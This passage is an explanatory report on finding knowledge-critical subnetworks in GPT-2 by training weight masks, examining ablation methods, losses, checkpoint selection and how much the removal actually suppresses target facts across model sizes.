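# Domain-specific subnetworks in GPT-2: finding them by ablation, and what their separability says about modular knowledge in transformers

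## GPT-2, ablation and what would count as a module

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI released in 2019. Each model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Everything it has learned, from spelling to the fact that a house is a building, is stored in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Researchers study these weights by ablation, which means switching off part of a trained model and seeing what it can no longer do. In *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) switched off on average 1.4% of the weights they searched in GPT-2. The model largely lost a chosen handful of facts but kept most of its other abilities. They call such a set of weights a knowledge-critical subnetwork, where "subnetwork" means any subset of the model's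 parts, whether or not it could work alone.

The word "module" suggests a part with one job that can be identified and removed, like a car's fuel pump. If deleting a small part of GPT-2 removes one body of knowledge and leaves the rest intact, that is evidence for such a part, but weaker evidence than it seems. How much weaker depends on how GPT-2 is built, what the experimenter puts in place of the deleted part, and what counts as a module.

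### The parts of GPT-2

GPT-2 splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 50,257. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest model, and the model adds a second vector for the token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as the start of a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

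GPT-2 has a stack of blocks between its embedding and unembedding. The blocks share a layout, but each has its own weights. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately.

The attention layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head has four matrices:

- The query and key matrices determine where the head looks. The head multiplies the current position's vector by the query matrix, multiplies the vectors at that position and all earlier ones by the key matrix, and compares the results to get a set of weights that add up to one.
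- The value matrix extracts what the head will carry over from those positions.
- The output matrix writes the weighted mixture into the residual stream at the current position.

Because the heads in a layer add their outputs independently, deleting one head removes only its term from the sum. Later layers receive the changed sum, so the deletion can still affect them.

The feed-forward layer has two matrices. In the smallest GPT-2, the first matrix turns the 768 numbers of the stream into 3,072, a nonlinear function pushes strongly negative values toward zero, and the second matrix turns the 3,072 back into 768. Each of the 3,072 intermediate numbers is a neuron. Its incoming weights determine what it responds to, and its outgoing weights determine what it adds to the stream.

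An experimenter can therefore ablate units of very different sizes. In GPT-2 small, a neuron accounts for 1,536 weights and a head for about 197,000, out of some 7.1 million in the matrices of one block. Bayazit and colleagues search only the upper half of the blocks and leave the embeddings, biases and normalization parameters alone. That leaves about 42 million searchable weights in GPT-2 small, so removing 1.4% of them means removing roughly 600,000 weights, which is a lot for a dozen or so facts.

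| Model | Parameters | Blocks | Width of the stream | Heads per block | Neurons per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 124 million | 12 | 768 | 12 | 3,072 |
| Medium | 355 million | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 4,096 |
| Large | 774 million | 36 | 1,280 | 20 | 5,120 |
| XL | 1,558 million | 48 | 1,600 | 25 | 6,400 |

The block counts and widths come from the paper that introduced the models, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). The head counts come from *Model Selection Guide*, an online guide to models for interpretability work. Published sources differ on the parameter and block counts. Radford and colleagues give 117 million and 345 million parameters for the two smaller models, and many later papers copy them, but the table uses the figures OpenAI gave in its follow-up on the release. Bayazit and colleagues give 42 layers for XL, which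 looks like a mistake, since the original paper has 48.

### Switching a part off

Ablating a weight usually means setting it to zero, which cuts one connection. A mask records which connections to cut, with a zero or a one for every weight. Bayazit and colleagues find their mask by training it. The choice of zero seems to matter little for weights. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compared zeroing weights with replacing them by their overall mean and found almost the same disturbance in the models' predictions, because the mean is tiny compared with the weights it replaces.

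Neurons and heads are harder to ablate because the experimenter often overwrites an activation, the value that the part produces on a given input, and must choose a replacement. Common choices are zero, the part's mean over many inputs, and its value on some other input, which is known as resampling. Suppose a neuron averages 3.0, never falls below 2, and takes the value 3.4 on the present text. Zeroing writes 0, mean ablation writes 3.0, and resampling might write 2.7. Only the resampled value is certain to be one the neuron produces. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes an activation as a mean plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zeroing removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation.

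In this example, zeroing does more than delete information, because training fitted the later layers to inputs between, say, 2 and 5, not to 0. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the general point that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson split the resulting damage into two kinds. "Deletion" is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. "Spoofing" is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

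Li and Janson also estimated the size of the second kind, spoofing. They tested GPT-2 small on a task in which the model reads a sentence about two people and has to name the one who receives an object. For each head and feed-forward layer, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage. For the median component, this constant caused only 11% of the damage that zeroing caused, 33% of the damage from mean ablation and 18% of the damage from resampling. None of these replacements carries any information about the input, so any damage beyond that of the best constant is spoofing. On this task, spoofing therefore made up nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical component.

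GPT-2 may be especially prone to this problem. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the units most responsive to various grammatical phenomena in several models, once with zeros and once with means, and correlated the accuracy drops from the two methods. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, but only 0.541 for GPT-2, the lowest of all. The other models' mean activations are close to zero, while GPT-2's often are not. Results from zeroing neurons or heads in GPT-2 therefore need more caution than the same results in a newer model. Masking weights avoids the most direct form of the problem, but zeroing a weight still changes the activations downstream and may push them outside their normal range.

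### Perplexity

To see whether a fact has gone, most of the GPT-2 work uses perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct tokens. Lower is better. With two tokens:

- Before ablation the model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, and the perplexity is 1/√(0.5 × 0.125) = 4.
- After ablation it gives them 0.05 and 0.0125, and the perplexity is 40.

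A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Bayazit and colleagues turn each fact into a sentence with the last word missing, such as "A house is a", and measure perplexity on the missing word alone. For one group of 19 facts about locations, GPT-2 small starts at a perplexity of 198, which corresponds to a typical probability of about half a percent for the right word. The model therefore "knows" facts to varying degrees, often only slightly. Raw increases in perplexity can mislead because they depend on the starting probability. A tenfold fall in the right word's probability adds 900 points if it starts at 1/100 but only 18 if it starts at 1/2.

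### Superposition

The main theoretical reason to doubt that a neuron could belong to a single body of knowledge is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction in the space of activations. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored in these nearly perpendicular directions interfere, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, they stored more than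 two, since rare features are seldom active at the same time and so seldom interfere.

Knowledge of particular facts is about as rare as features get, because most text has nothing to do with any one of them. If GPT-2 stores facts in this way, many neurons will serve several unrelated ones. Neurons that respond to unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they seem to be the rule. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations of about 307,000 GPT-2 neurons, in which only 5,203 explanations, under 2%, captured more than half of a neuron's variance. (The post also warns against treating the two ideas as one: superposition is only one possible explanation of polysemantic neurons.)

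Deleting a polysemantic neuron damages every function it contributes to. Bayazit and colleagues suggest this is why their masks over whole neurons harmed unrelated facts, while their masks over single weights mostly did not. A search over weights can cut one of a neuron's connections and leave the others intact.

### Five tests for a module

Researchers don't agree on what counts as a module in a neural network. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a post from a 2022 research program for AI alignment, reviews definitions that look for clusters in the graph of connections and finds that they work poorly for transformers, whose attention layers are hard to represent as a graph. In this report, a module is a part of the network that does one job, is needed for that job but not for others, and can be identified independently of the search that found it. The report uses five tests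 to check whether a part meets this definition.

A part is *necessary* for a target, the knowledge or skill in question, if removing the part destroys the target. The effect should be compared with a random baseline, the removal of equally many parts chosen at random. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, zeroing five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on mathematical word problems by about 41%, while zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6%. Mean ablation of the selected heads lowered it by 36%, so the result does not depend on using zero as the replacement value.

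*Selectivity* means that the knowledge or skills chosen as a control survive the ablation. How much a pass shows depends on the control. A part that passes when the control is general English text may fail when the control is a set of closely related facts.

From here on, "separability" refers only to what these two tests measure, which is the extent to which one can remove the target without loss on the control. Experimenters report it for a single ablation or as a curve over many. Some researchers use the word more strictly, for the degree to which different parts of a system are each solely responsible for different tasks. Removal experiments by themselves cannot establish sole responsibility. Cutting a lamp's cord at any point puts out that lamp and no other, so every inch of the cord passes the tests for necessity and selectivity, even though the cord doesn't produce the light.

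A part is *sufficient* if it can do the job with little else. *Searching for Modularity* proposes testing this by removing everything from a model except its code-writing part, giving it a passage of Shakespeare, and seeing whether it continues with code. The post also notes that this test can be gamed by altering the unembedding so that the model outputs code while the rest of it still processes Shakespeare as before.

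Neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other. Researchers often test both by patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the direction matters, because copying from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is enough to restore the behavior, while copying the opposite way tests whether the behavior needs it. The two tests can disagree when components are redundant. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for an idealized model that if several components each carry enough evidence to settle an answer, patching in any one of them can flip the answer, while deleting any one of them has no effect.

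Sufficiency is also the test most sensitive to the replacement value. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the components it had identified as responsible for a prediction and overwrote the rest. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the rest were set to zero and in 3% when they were resampled. Much of what a model writes into the stream works against the token it finally predicts. Zeroing removes that opposition, which makes the remaining components look more capable than they are. When the same study removed the responsible components instead, the results for the three kinds of replacement were within seven points of each other.

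*Uniqueness* means that independent searches for the same target find the same part. The usual measure is overlap (IoU), the size of the intersection of two sets divided by the size of their union. Two masks of 100 weights that share 20 have an overlap of 20/180, or 11%. The baseline is the overlap expected by chance, which is low for small masks. Two random selections of 1.4% of the weights overlap by about 0.7%. Low overlap suggests that the search found one of many sets of weights whose removal has a similar effect.

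Two parts are *independent* if removing both has the same effects as removing each separately. Suppose ablating the part for one topic multiplies perplexity on that topic by five and leaves perplexity on a second topic unchanged, and ablating the second topic's part does the reverse. Ablating both should then multiply each perplexity by five. Effects should be compared on a logarithmic scale, where separate effects tend to add up, because on raw perplexity two unrelated injuries to the same topic would look like an interaction. GPT-2's architecture doesn't guarantee independence. Heads and neurons add their outputs to the residual stream separately, but every later layer responds nonlinearly to the sum.

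## How a mask is trained to remove chosen facts from GPT-2

Bayazit and colleagues choose a list of facts to remove, then train a mask to identify which of GPT-2's weights to delete. Training changes only the mask, which has one entry for each searchable weight, and leaves GPT-2's weights frozen. The resulting mask depends on the chosen facts, the training losses and a few settings that limit the search from the start.

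### Target facts and control facts

The facts come from two public databases. WordNet is a dictionary that links nouns to broader categories, and ConceptNet collects everyday knowledge with more varied relations, such as what things are made of or used for. Both store a fact as a triplet of head, relation and tail, such as (chart, IsA, map). A template turns the triplet into a sentence, in this case "A chart is a map". Bayazit and colleagues use only facts whose tail is a single token, so the model has to predict only one token for each fact.

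The researchers try several templates for each fact and keep the one on which the model does best, because they want to remove facts it already predicts with some confidence. GPT-2 small's average perplexity on the ten target sets ranges from 52 to 518 with the chosen wording, but it averages 3,231 on other wordings of target facts.

Each target set comes from random walks of three steps along the links of the database, starting from a randomly chosen concept. Starting from "fruit" in ConceptNet, the first step yields "A fruit can be eaten" and "A wine comprises of a fruit", and the next yields "Champagne is a type of wine". One filter allows each head only one tail. Another limits how many facts share a tail, since otherwise a mask could succeed by suppressing one or two words. That limit is fairly loose, as the 19 facts in the location set have only seven different tails. The seven WordNet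 sets contain 11 to 19 facts each, and the three ConceptNet sets contain 36 to 40.

The control facts come from the same databases. WordNet provides 9,751 for training and 50 held out, and ConceptNet provides 5,455 for training and 606 held out. Bayazit and colleagues exclude every fact that shares an entity with any of the target sets. This lets them use one control set for all targets and keeps the control from working against the suppression, but it also makes selectivity easier to achieve. The control set contains no facts about charts and maps, so a mask that removed everything GPT-2 knows about maps might still pass. The control for general language is WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, which they split into 512-token chunks.

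### One trainable number per weight

Each searchable weight gets its own trainable number, l. The sigmoid function, σ(l) = 1/(1 + e^(−l)), converts this number into a probability that the weight belongs to the subnetwork. At every training step, a random draw turns the probability into a zero or a one. The procedure comes from Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, who used it to find the weights that a network needs for part of its task. It has three steps:

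1. Draw two random numbers, U₁ and U₂, uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute a score s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ), where τ is a constant called the temperature.
3. Set the mask entry m to 1 if s is above 0.5, and to 0 otherwise.

A mask entry m of 1 puts the corresponding weight w in the subnetwork. The losses are computed on the model with the subnetwork removed, where each weight has the effective value w × (1 − m).

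The noise in the second step comes from the Gumbel-Softmax trick. Csordás and colleagues prove that it makes m equal to 1 with probability exactly σ(l), whatever the temperature. Because m is random, each training step deletes a slightly different set of weights. They require the mask to contain only zeros and ones because values in between could rescale the weights, and the resulting network might compute something new.

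The threshold in the third step creates a difficulty for training. A tiny change in l almost never flips m, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gradient descent has nothing to follow. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which writes the mask entry as

m = [1(s > 0.5) − s] + s

where 1(s > 0.5) is one if the condition holds and zero if it doesn't. In the forward pass the two copies of s cancel, which leaves a zero or a one. In the backward pass the software treats the bracket as a constant, so m appears to change one for one with s.

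Take a weight of 0.12 with l = −0.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.45, and let τ be 1.

- **Forward pass.** Suppose the draw gives U₁ = 0.6 and U₂ = 0.3. Their logarithms are −0.511 and −1.204, the ratio is 0.424, and the logarithm of the ratio is −0.857. The score is σ(−0.2 + 0.857) = 0.659. This exceeds 0.5, so m = 1 and the weight's effective value is 0.12 × (1 − 1) = 0.
- **Backward pass.** Suppose the total loss would rise at a rate of 0.5 if the effective value rose. Increasing m lowers the effective value, so the gradient with respect to m is −0.12 × 0.5 = −0.06. The slope of s with respect to l is 0.659 × 0.341 = 0.225, and the gradient with respect to l is −0.06 × 0.225 = −0.0135.

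The gradient is negative here, so gradient descent raises l, and the weight becomes more likely to end up in the subnetwork. With the learning rate of 0.2 that Bayazit and colleagues use, a plain gradient step would raise l by 0.0027. Their optimizer, AdamW, rescales steps by the size of recent gradients and would usually move l further. If the draw had instead left the weight in place, the gradient would still have reached l through s.

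All the numbers start at a probability of 0.45. Bayazit and colleagues say this should start the search with an empty subnetwork. That is true if one thresholds the probabilities at 0.5, as Csordás and colleagues do to obtain their final masks, but not for the masks drawn at random during training. By the proof above, the first random mask would delete about 45% of the searchable weights, some 19 million in GPT-2 small, and training would mostly restore weights.

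The starting probability seems to have little effect on the share removed. In a small comparison, the share was 0.5% when starting from 0.25 and 1.1% when starting from 0.75. The effect on the target facts was far less stable. Starting from 0.75, the increase in perplexity ranged from 4.6 to more than 26,000.

### The four losses

Training minimizes a weighted sum of four losses. Three of them use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical.

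The suppression loss is the divergence between a uniform distribution, in which all 50,257 tokens are equally likely, and the remaining model's prediction for the last word of a target fact. The formula doesn't include the correct word. If the vocabulary had four words and the model gave them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with the correct word first, the loss would be 0.43. Flattening the prediction to 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 would reduce it to 0.05. Moving the 0.7 to a wrong word would leave it at 0.43, even though the model would no longer give the right answer. The loss is therefore lower for masks that make the model uncertain than for masks that make it confidently wrong.

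Two maintenance losses, one for the control facts and one for WikiText-2, measure the divergence between the predictions of the original model and the model left after masking. They compare the whole distribution, so a mask that kept the right word's probability but changed the probabilities of other words would still incur a loss, as would a mask that corrected the original model's mistakes.

The last loss, the average of σ(l) over all the weights, penalizes the subnetwork's size. It pushes every l down, so a weight stays in the subnetwork only if removing it from GPT-2 reduces the other losses enough to outweigh the penalty.

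The suppression loss has a weight of 1.5, and the maintenance losses have a weight of 1 each. The size penalty starts at 2 and rises steadily to 3 in the second half of training. For GPT-2 small, training takes 40,000 steps, and each step uses the entire target set, 250 control facts and ten chunks of WikiText-2. The mask therefore trains on every target fact 40,000 times and on every WordNet control fact about 1,000 times.

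Bayazit and colleagues measure removal on the same facts they trained the mask to remove, though they also test new wordings of them. That suits the aim of suppressing a given list, but it can't show that the mask has found where GPT-2 stores its knowledge of locations in general. In a related experiment, *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used an existing method, ROME, to overwrite facts in GPT-2 XL, then trained a single mask over the rewritten weights to undo the changes. The mask reversed 83% of the edits it was trained on and 82% of edits left out of its training, which is good evidence that the edits have something in common.

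Holmov and colleagues also use a size penalty that drops to zero once the removed share is below a set limit, and a restoration loss that drops to zero once the original answer leads by a set margin. In the GPT-2 search for target facts, all four losses stay active until the end of training. The final share of weights removed therefore depends on how the losses were balanced against each other, and isn't necessarily the smallest that would work.

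### Training without one of the losses

Bayazit and colleagues dropped each loss in turn to check what it contributes. The table shows the resulting changes in perplexity for GPT-2 small, averaged over three target sets and two random seeds.

| Losses used | Removed share | Target facts | Control facts | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.4% | +378.1 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| No suppression loss | 0.5% | −7.2 | −3.2 | +0.2 |
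| No loss on control facts | 0.2% | +21,141.1 | +1,697.5 | +0.2 |
| No loss on WikiText-2 | 0.8% | +259.8 | +9.0 | +25.9 |

Without the suppression loss, the model gets slightly better at the control facts, and the improvement carries over to the target facts, so deleting weights can evidently tune a model to a type of sentence as well as damage it.

The third row shows the result when the training loss omits the control facts. The search then finds a much smaller set of about 85,000 weights, and removing them nearly destroys the model's ability to complete sentences of this kind on any subject. Performance on WikiText-2 barely changes, so an experimenter who used only general text as a control would have wrongly reported a tiny, highly selective subnetwork for locations or communication.

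Dropping the loss on WikiText-2 has the opposite effect, harming the control facts only mildly but raising perplexity on general text by 26 from a starting value of 38. Suppression of the target facts also becomes unreliable, with changes ranging from −1.5 to +401.7. Bayazit and colleagues didn't drop the size penalty, because without it the search stays at its initial size.

They also varied the loss weights, setting one at a time to 3 and the others to 1, for two target sets and one seed. Target perplexity rose by an average of only 17 when the WikiText-2 loss had the largest weight, 81 when the control-fact loss did, and 12,516 when the suppression loss did. In the last case, perplexity on the control facts stayed level on average. The 12,516 is the mean of 682 and 24,351, so it is a poor guide to a typical run, but the ordering supports their decision to give suppression the largest weight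 of the three.

Bayazit and colleagues also trained a mask solely to find a subnetwork that predicts the right words by itself. This subnetwork contained 0.2% of the searchable weights. Removing it from the full model raised perplexity by 154 on the target facts but also by 84 on the control facts, so it was not specific to its targets. The researchers suspect that such weights can compute the answers in isolation without being responsible for them in the full model. When they added this objective to the other four, the model retained the control facts, but the share of weights removed rose from 1.4% to 4.3%.

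### Which weights the search covers

Bayazit and colleagues leave the embeddings, biases and normalization parameters out of the search because earlier work found no advantage in masking them for general tasks. Newer evidence suggests that the embeddings matter for removing knowledge. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) added a step to existing erasure methods that deletes features related to a concept from the token embeddings. When they retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to see how much of the erased knowledge came back, accuracy recovered to 35% with the extra step, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods. These figures come from different models and erasure methods, so they don't carry over to GPT-2. Still, GPT-2 small has about 39 million embedding weights, nearly as many as the search covers, and the mask leaves whatever they encode about a target concept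 in place.

Bayazit and colleagues skip the lower half of the blocks because early layers handle basic features of language that factual knowledge may depend on. They compared four ranges of blocks, using four target sets and two seeds. In the table below, the number of removed weights is calculated from the removed share and the size of a block, and the last three columns show changes in perplexity.

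| Blocks searched | Removed share | Weights removed | Target facts | Control facts | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 4.4% | 3.7 million | +242.7 | +11.8 | +1.3 |
| Top 9 | 2.7% | 1.7 million | +669.7 | −1.4 | +1.0 |
| Top 6 | 1.4% | 590,000 | +870.4 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| Top 3 | 0.8% | 170,000 | +1,185.0 | +4.2 | +0.4 |

Searching all 12 blocks gave the worst result on every measure. Bayazit and colleagues take this as support for the view that knowledge depends on representations in the lower layers. But any mask over the top six blocks is also a possible mask over all 12, with the lower entries left at zero, so the wider search could have found the better solution. Its failure to do so may reflect the difficulty of training 85 million mask entries at once more than what the lower layers contain.

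Since the results for the top three and top six blocks were similar, they chose six to cover more of the model. Their subnetworks could therefore only be found in the upper half, so finding them there is no evidence that the facts are stored there. Deleting 170,000 weights in the top quarter of the model did at least as much harm to the target facts as deleting 590,000 across the top half, though performance on the control facts was a few points worse.

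### Choosing which checkpoint to report

Bayazit and colleagues save copies of the mask, called checkpoints, during training and report one of them. They first look for a checkpoint that meets strict limits on the changes in perplexity. If none does, they try the next set of limits.

| Round | Target facts, at least | Control facts, at most | WikiText-2, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +35 | +5 | +1 |
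| 2 | +40 | +7 | +2 |
| 3 | +40 | +10 | +3 |
| 4 | +50 | +15 | +4 |

If all four rounds fail, they report the last checkpoint.

They then report these same quantities as results, so a reported increase of less than 5 points on the control facts is partly a product of the selection. Their statistics list only one held-out set of control facts per database, with just 50 facts for WordNet, so they probably selected and reported on the same facts.

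Two details suggest that the checkpoint selection doesn't create the effect. In the comparison of layers, searches over the top six blocks produced about 104 valid checkpoints each, so a typical result isn't a lucky checkpoint from an otherwise failed run. The reported average for the building set also includes one failed run out of three, which raised target perplexity by only 13.2, below the limit of every round.

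The selection matters more for the comparison with random deletion. The random baseline removes the same share of weights from each matrix as the trained mask, which is stricter than spreading deletions evenly over the upper half. That makes it a sound comparison for damage to the target facts. But the comparison is unfair for damage to the control facts, because only the trained mask was optimized and selected to keep that damage low.

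### How many weights go with each fact

The mask can remove weights from six blocks of GPT-2 small. Each block has 4 × 768² weights in its attention matrices and 8 × 768² in its feed-forward matrices, for a total of 42.5 million across the six. The WordNet target sets contain 14 facts on average, so removing roughly 600,000 of these weights means removing about 42,000 per fact.

The number of weights removed per fact varies widely. The mask for the building set removes 1.6% of the weights for 11 facts, or about 62,000 per fact. The mask for swimming, a ConceptNet set, removes 1.0% for 40 facts, or about 11,000 per fact. On average, the ConceptNet sets have more than twice as many facts as the WordNet sets, yet their masks are smaller, removing 0.9% of the weights. If every fact had its own weights and the search removed only those, larger sets should need larger masks. The comparison is imperfect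 because the facts in each ConceptNet set concern a single concept and may share weights, but it doesn't support the idea that GPT-2 uses 42,000 weights to store a fact.

The search also has a lot of room to overfit, because it makes 42.5 million yes-or-no choices to suppress about a dozen predictions, and only the control data and the size penalty constrain those choices. Bayazit and colleagues raise this concern when they explain why they also tried a coarser mask.

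### Masks over neurons

The coarser mask has one entry for each input to a matrix, which covers all the weights from that input. In the second feed-forward matrix, each input is a neuron, and deleting it removes the 768 weights through which it writes to the residual stream. In the matrices that read from the stream, each input is one of the stream's 768 numbers, and deleting it removes that number from one matrix's input but not from the others'. This reduces the search from 42.5 million choices to a few tens of thousands.

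Neuron masks give the search fewer choices, so it has less room to fit quirks of a particular list of facts. In GPT-2 small, however, neuron masks were the ones that harmed unrelated facts. They removed about 5% of the searchable weights, and no neuron-mask checkpoint counted as valid in the experiment that varied the loss weights.

Neurons are sometimes fine enough for this kind of search. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) adapted the method to neurons and attention heads in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Each mask targets one fact in one format, such as a country's official language asked as an open question. The controls are the same fact in other formats, such as multiple choice, and other facts of the same kind in the same format, so they are much closer to the target than in the GPT-2 experiments. The losses also differ. The suppression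 loss moves the probability of the right answer toward chance instead of flattening the whole prediction. An added sufficiency loss rewards units whose activations restore the answer when copied into a run on a prompt with the country's name blanked out.

Elhelo and colleagues tested the masks on wordings they had left out of training. For official languages in the model OLMo-2-7B, deleting the selected units lowered accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the controls fell by at most 8%. Neuron masks may thus have failed in GPT-2 small because of the model's size or because they had to remove a dozen facts at once, and not only because its neurons share many functions.

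## What GPT-2 loses when the masked weights are removed

After training a mask, Bayazit and colleagues delete the weights it selects and measure perplexity again. The table shows their averages for GPT-2 small over seven sets of target facts from WordNet and three from ConceptNet, with three random seeds per set. The removal rows show changes from the intact model.

| | Removed share | Target facts | Control facts | WikiText-2 |
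|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, intact model | – | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| WordNet, trained mask | 1.4% | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| WordNet, random weights | 1.4% | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| ConceptNet, intact model | – | 429.0 | 172.3 | 37.7 |
| ConceptNet, trained mask | 0.9% | +636.4 | +2.8 | +0.2 |
| ConceptNet, random weights | 0.9% | +21.0 | +14.6 | +1.5 |

The trained masks raised perplexity on the target facts 24 times as much as random deletion did for WordNet and 30 times as much for ConceptNet. They barely affected the controls, with no set's average change exceeding 3.2 points on the control facts or 0.8 on WikiText-2. By these figures, the masks pass the tests for necessity and, with unrelated facts as the control, selectivity.

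The increase of 591 is an average of very unequal results, so it does not by itself show that the facts are gone. One WordNet set, magnitude, accounts for more than half of it.

### How much less likely the right words became

Perplexity on a single missing word is the inverse of the right answer's typical probability, so dividing the perplexity after removal by the perplexity before shows how many times less likely the right answer has become. For the magnitude facts, perplexity rises from about 300 to about 2,500, a factor of roughly eight. For the building facts, it rises from 52 to 114, a factor of about two. The table gives this factor for the weakest and strongest of the three runs on each set. The last column shows the average number of places the right word fell in the model's ranking of all 50,257 tokens.

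| Fact set | Facts | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Times less likely | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 11 | 52 | 114 | 1.3–3.2 | 84 |
| Communication | 16 | 96 | 201 | 1.6–2.7 | 117 |
| Change | 13 | 110 | 677 | 1.4–13.8 | 139 |
| Statement | 16 | 170 | 323 | 1.3–2.5 | 155 |
| Location | 19 | 198 | 1,009 | 3.4–7.1 | 345 |
| Representation | 12 | 211 | 433 | 1.5–2.6 | 38 |
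| Magnitude | 12 | 300 | 2,517 | 6.8–9.9 | 1,369 |
| Fruit | 36 | 382 | 1,126 | 1.8–4.8 | 1,165 |
| Sun | 36 | 388 | 1,276 | 2.3–4.2 | 332 |
| Swimming | 40 | 518 | 795 | 1.5–1.6 | 412 |

Removing the masked weights made the correct word on average about three times less likely for the WordNet sets and two and a half times less likely for the ConceptNet sets. Averaging on a logarithmic scale keeps a few extreme runs from dominating these figures. Removing random weights made the correct word about 10% less likely for WordNet and left it almost unchanged for ConceptNet. The trained masks therefore have a real effect, but it is much smaller than it appears from the raw perplexities.

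For some sets, the results depend heavily on the seed. The three masks for the change facts had the same targets, controls and settings, yet one made the right words 1.4 times less likely and another nearly 14 times. A weak result for a set may therefore reflect an unlucky search more than how GPT-2 stores those facts.

Even before any weights were removed, GPT-2 small also gave the right word a low probability, typically 0.6% for the WordNet facts and 0.2% for the ConceptNet facts. The right word ranked about 45th on average for WordNet and 291st for ConceptNet, so the experiment rarely took away an answer that the model would have given as its first choice. These low probabilities don't necessarily mean that the model lacked the facts, because a sentence such as "A house is a" has many true continuations that compete with "building".

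In one run each for the change and statement sets, the right words fell only 0.4 and 1.6 places on average, although perplexity rose by at least 31% in every run on those sets. "Suppressed" can therefore mean that the model became less confident while its ranking of words stayed much the same. The suppression loss rewards this flattening of the distribution, but the result was still far from uniform. At the average WordNet perplexity after removal, about 753, the right word is still some 67 times as likely as it would be if all tokens were equally likely. On the magnitude set, the right words fell much further, by well over a thousand places.

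### Deleting more weights and restoring some

Bayazit and colleagues also tested whether the suppression depended on an accidental combination of deletions, in which case removing more weights might have brought the facts back. After training, they deleted further weights at random, in steps of 0.5% of the searchable weights, and repeated this with five seeds. Small additional deletions did not restore the facts to any significant degree.

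Bayazit and colleagues also restored removed weights at random, in steps of 0.1%. Perplexity on the controls first rose, and only later fell back to its original level. They conclude that the masks are slightly overfit to the control data, though not to the target facts. Some deletions probably compensate for others, so a weight can end up in the mask because removing it repairs damage to the control facts, whatever its connection to the target. If so, the low damage to the controls depends on the whole combination of deletions.

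### Medium, large and XL

In the three larger models, Bayazit and colleagues searched for subnetworks only for the communication, location and representation facts, with two seeds per set. For these models, the table shows how many times less likely the right words became in each run. For GPT-2 small, it repeats the range over three runs.

| Model | Communication | Location | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
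| Small | 1.6–2.7 | 3.4–7.1 | 1.5–2.6 |
| Medium | 0.96 and 5.3 | 1.4 and 7.9 | 2.3 and 3.3 |
| Large | 3.1 and 57 | 13 and 20 | 29 and 219 |
| XL | 6.3 and 14 | 2.7 and 5.6 | 9.2 and 11 |

The masks suppressed the target facts in every run but one, where a mask for communication in GPT-2 medium made the right words slightly more likely. Medium also had the largest masks, which removed an average share of 3.6%, compared with 1.8% for large and 0.7% for XL. Suppression was about the same in small and medium, far stronger in large, and in between in XL. With six runs per model, and differences of up to 18-fold between two seeds, there may be no real trend with model size.

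Before the masked weights were removed, the larger models assigned higher but still low probabilities to the right words. XL had perplexities of 60 to 85 on these sets, which corresponds to probabilities of 1.2% to 1.7%.

Selectivity looks a little worse in XL than the raw figures suggest. The trained masks raised perplexity on the control facts by an average of 3.2 points, from a starting value of 30.8, while random deletion raised it by only 0.1. In GPT-2 small, random deletion raised it more than the trained masks did. Checkpoint selection probably contributes to this difference, because its strictest limit allows an increase of 5 points whatever the starting perplexity, which is 7% of the starting value in small but 16% in XL. Even so, the masks raised perplexity on the control facts by only about a tenth in XL, while perplexity on the target facts at least doubled in every XL run.

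### Masks over whole neurons

The coarser masks, which remove neurons and other whole inputs to a matrix, suppressed the facts more strongly on average but were much less selective.

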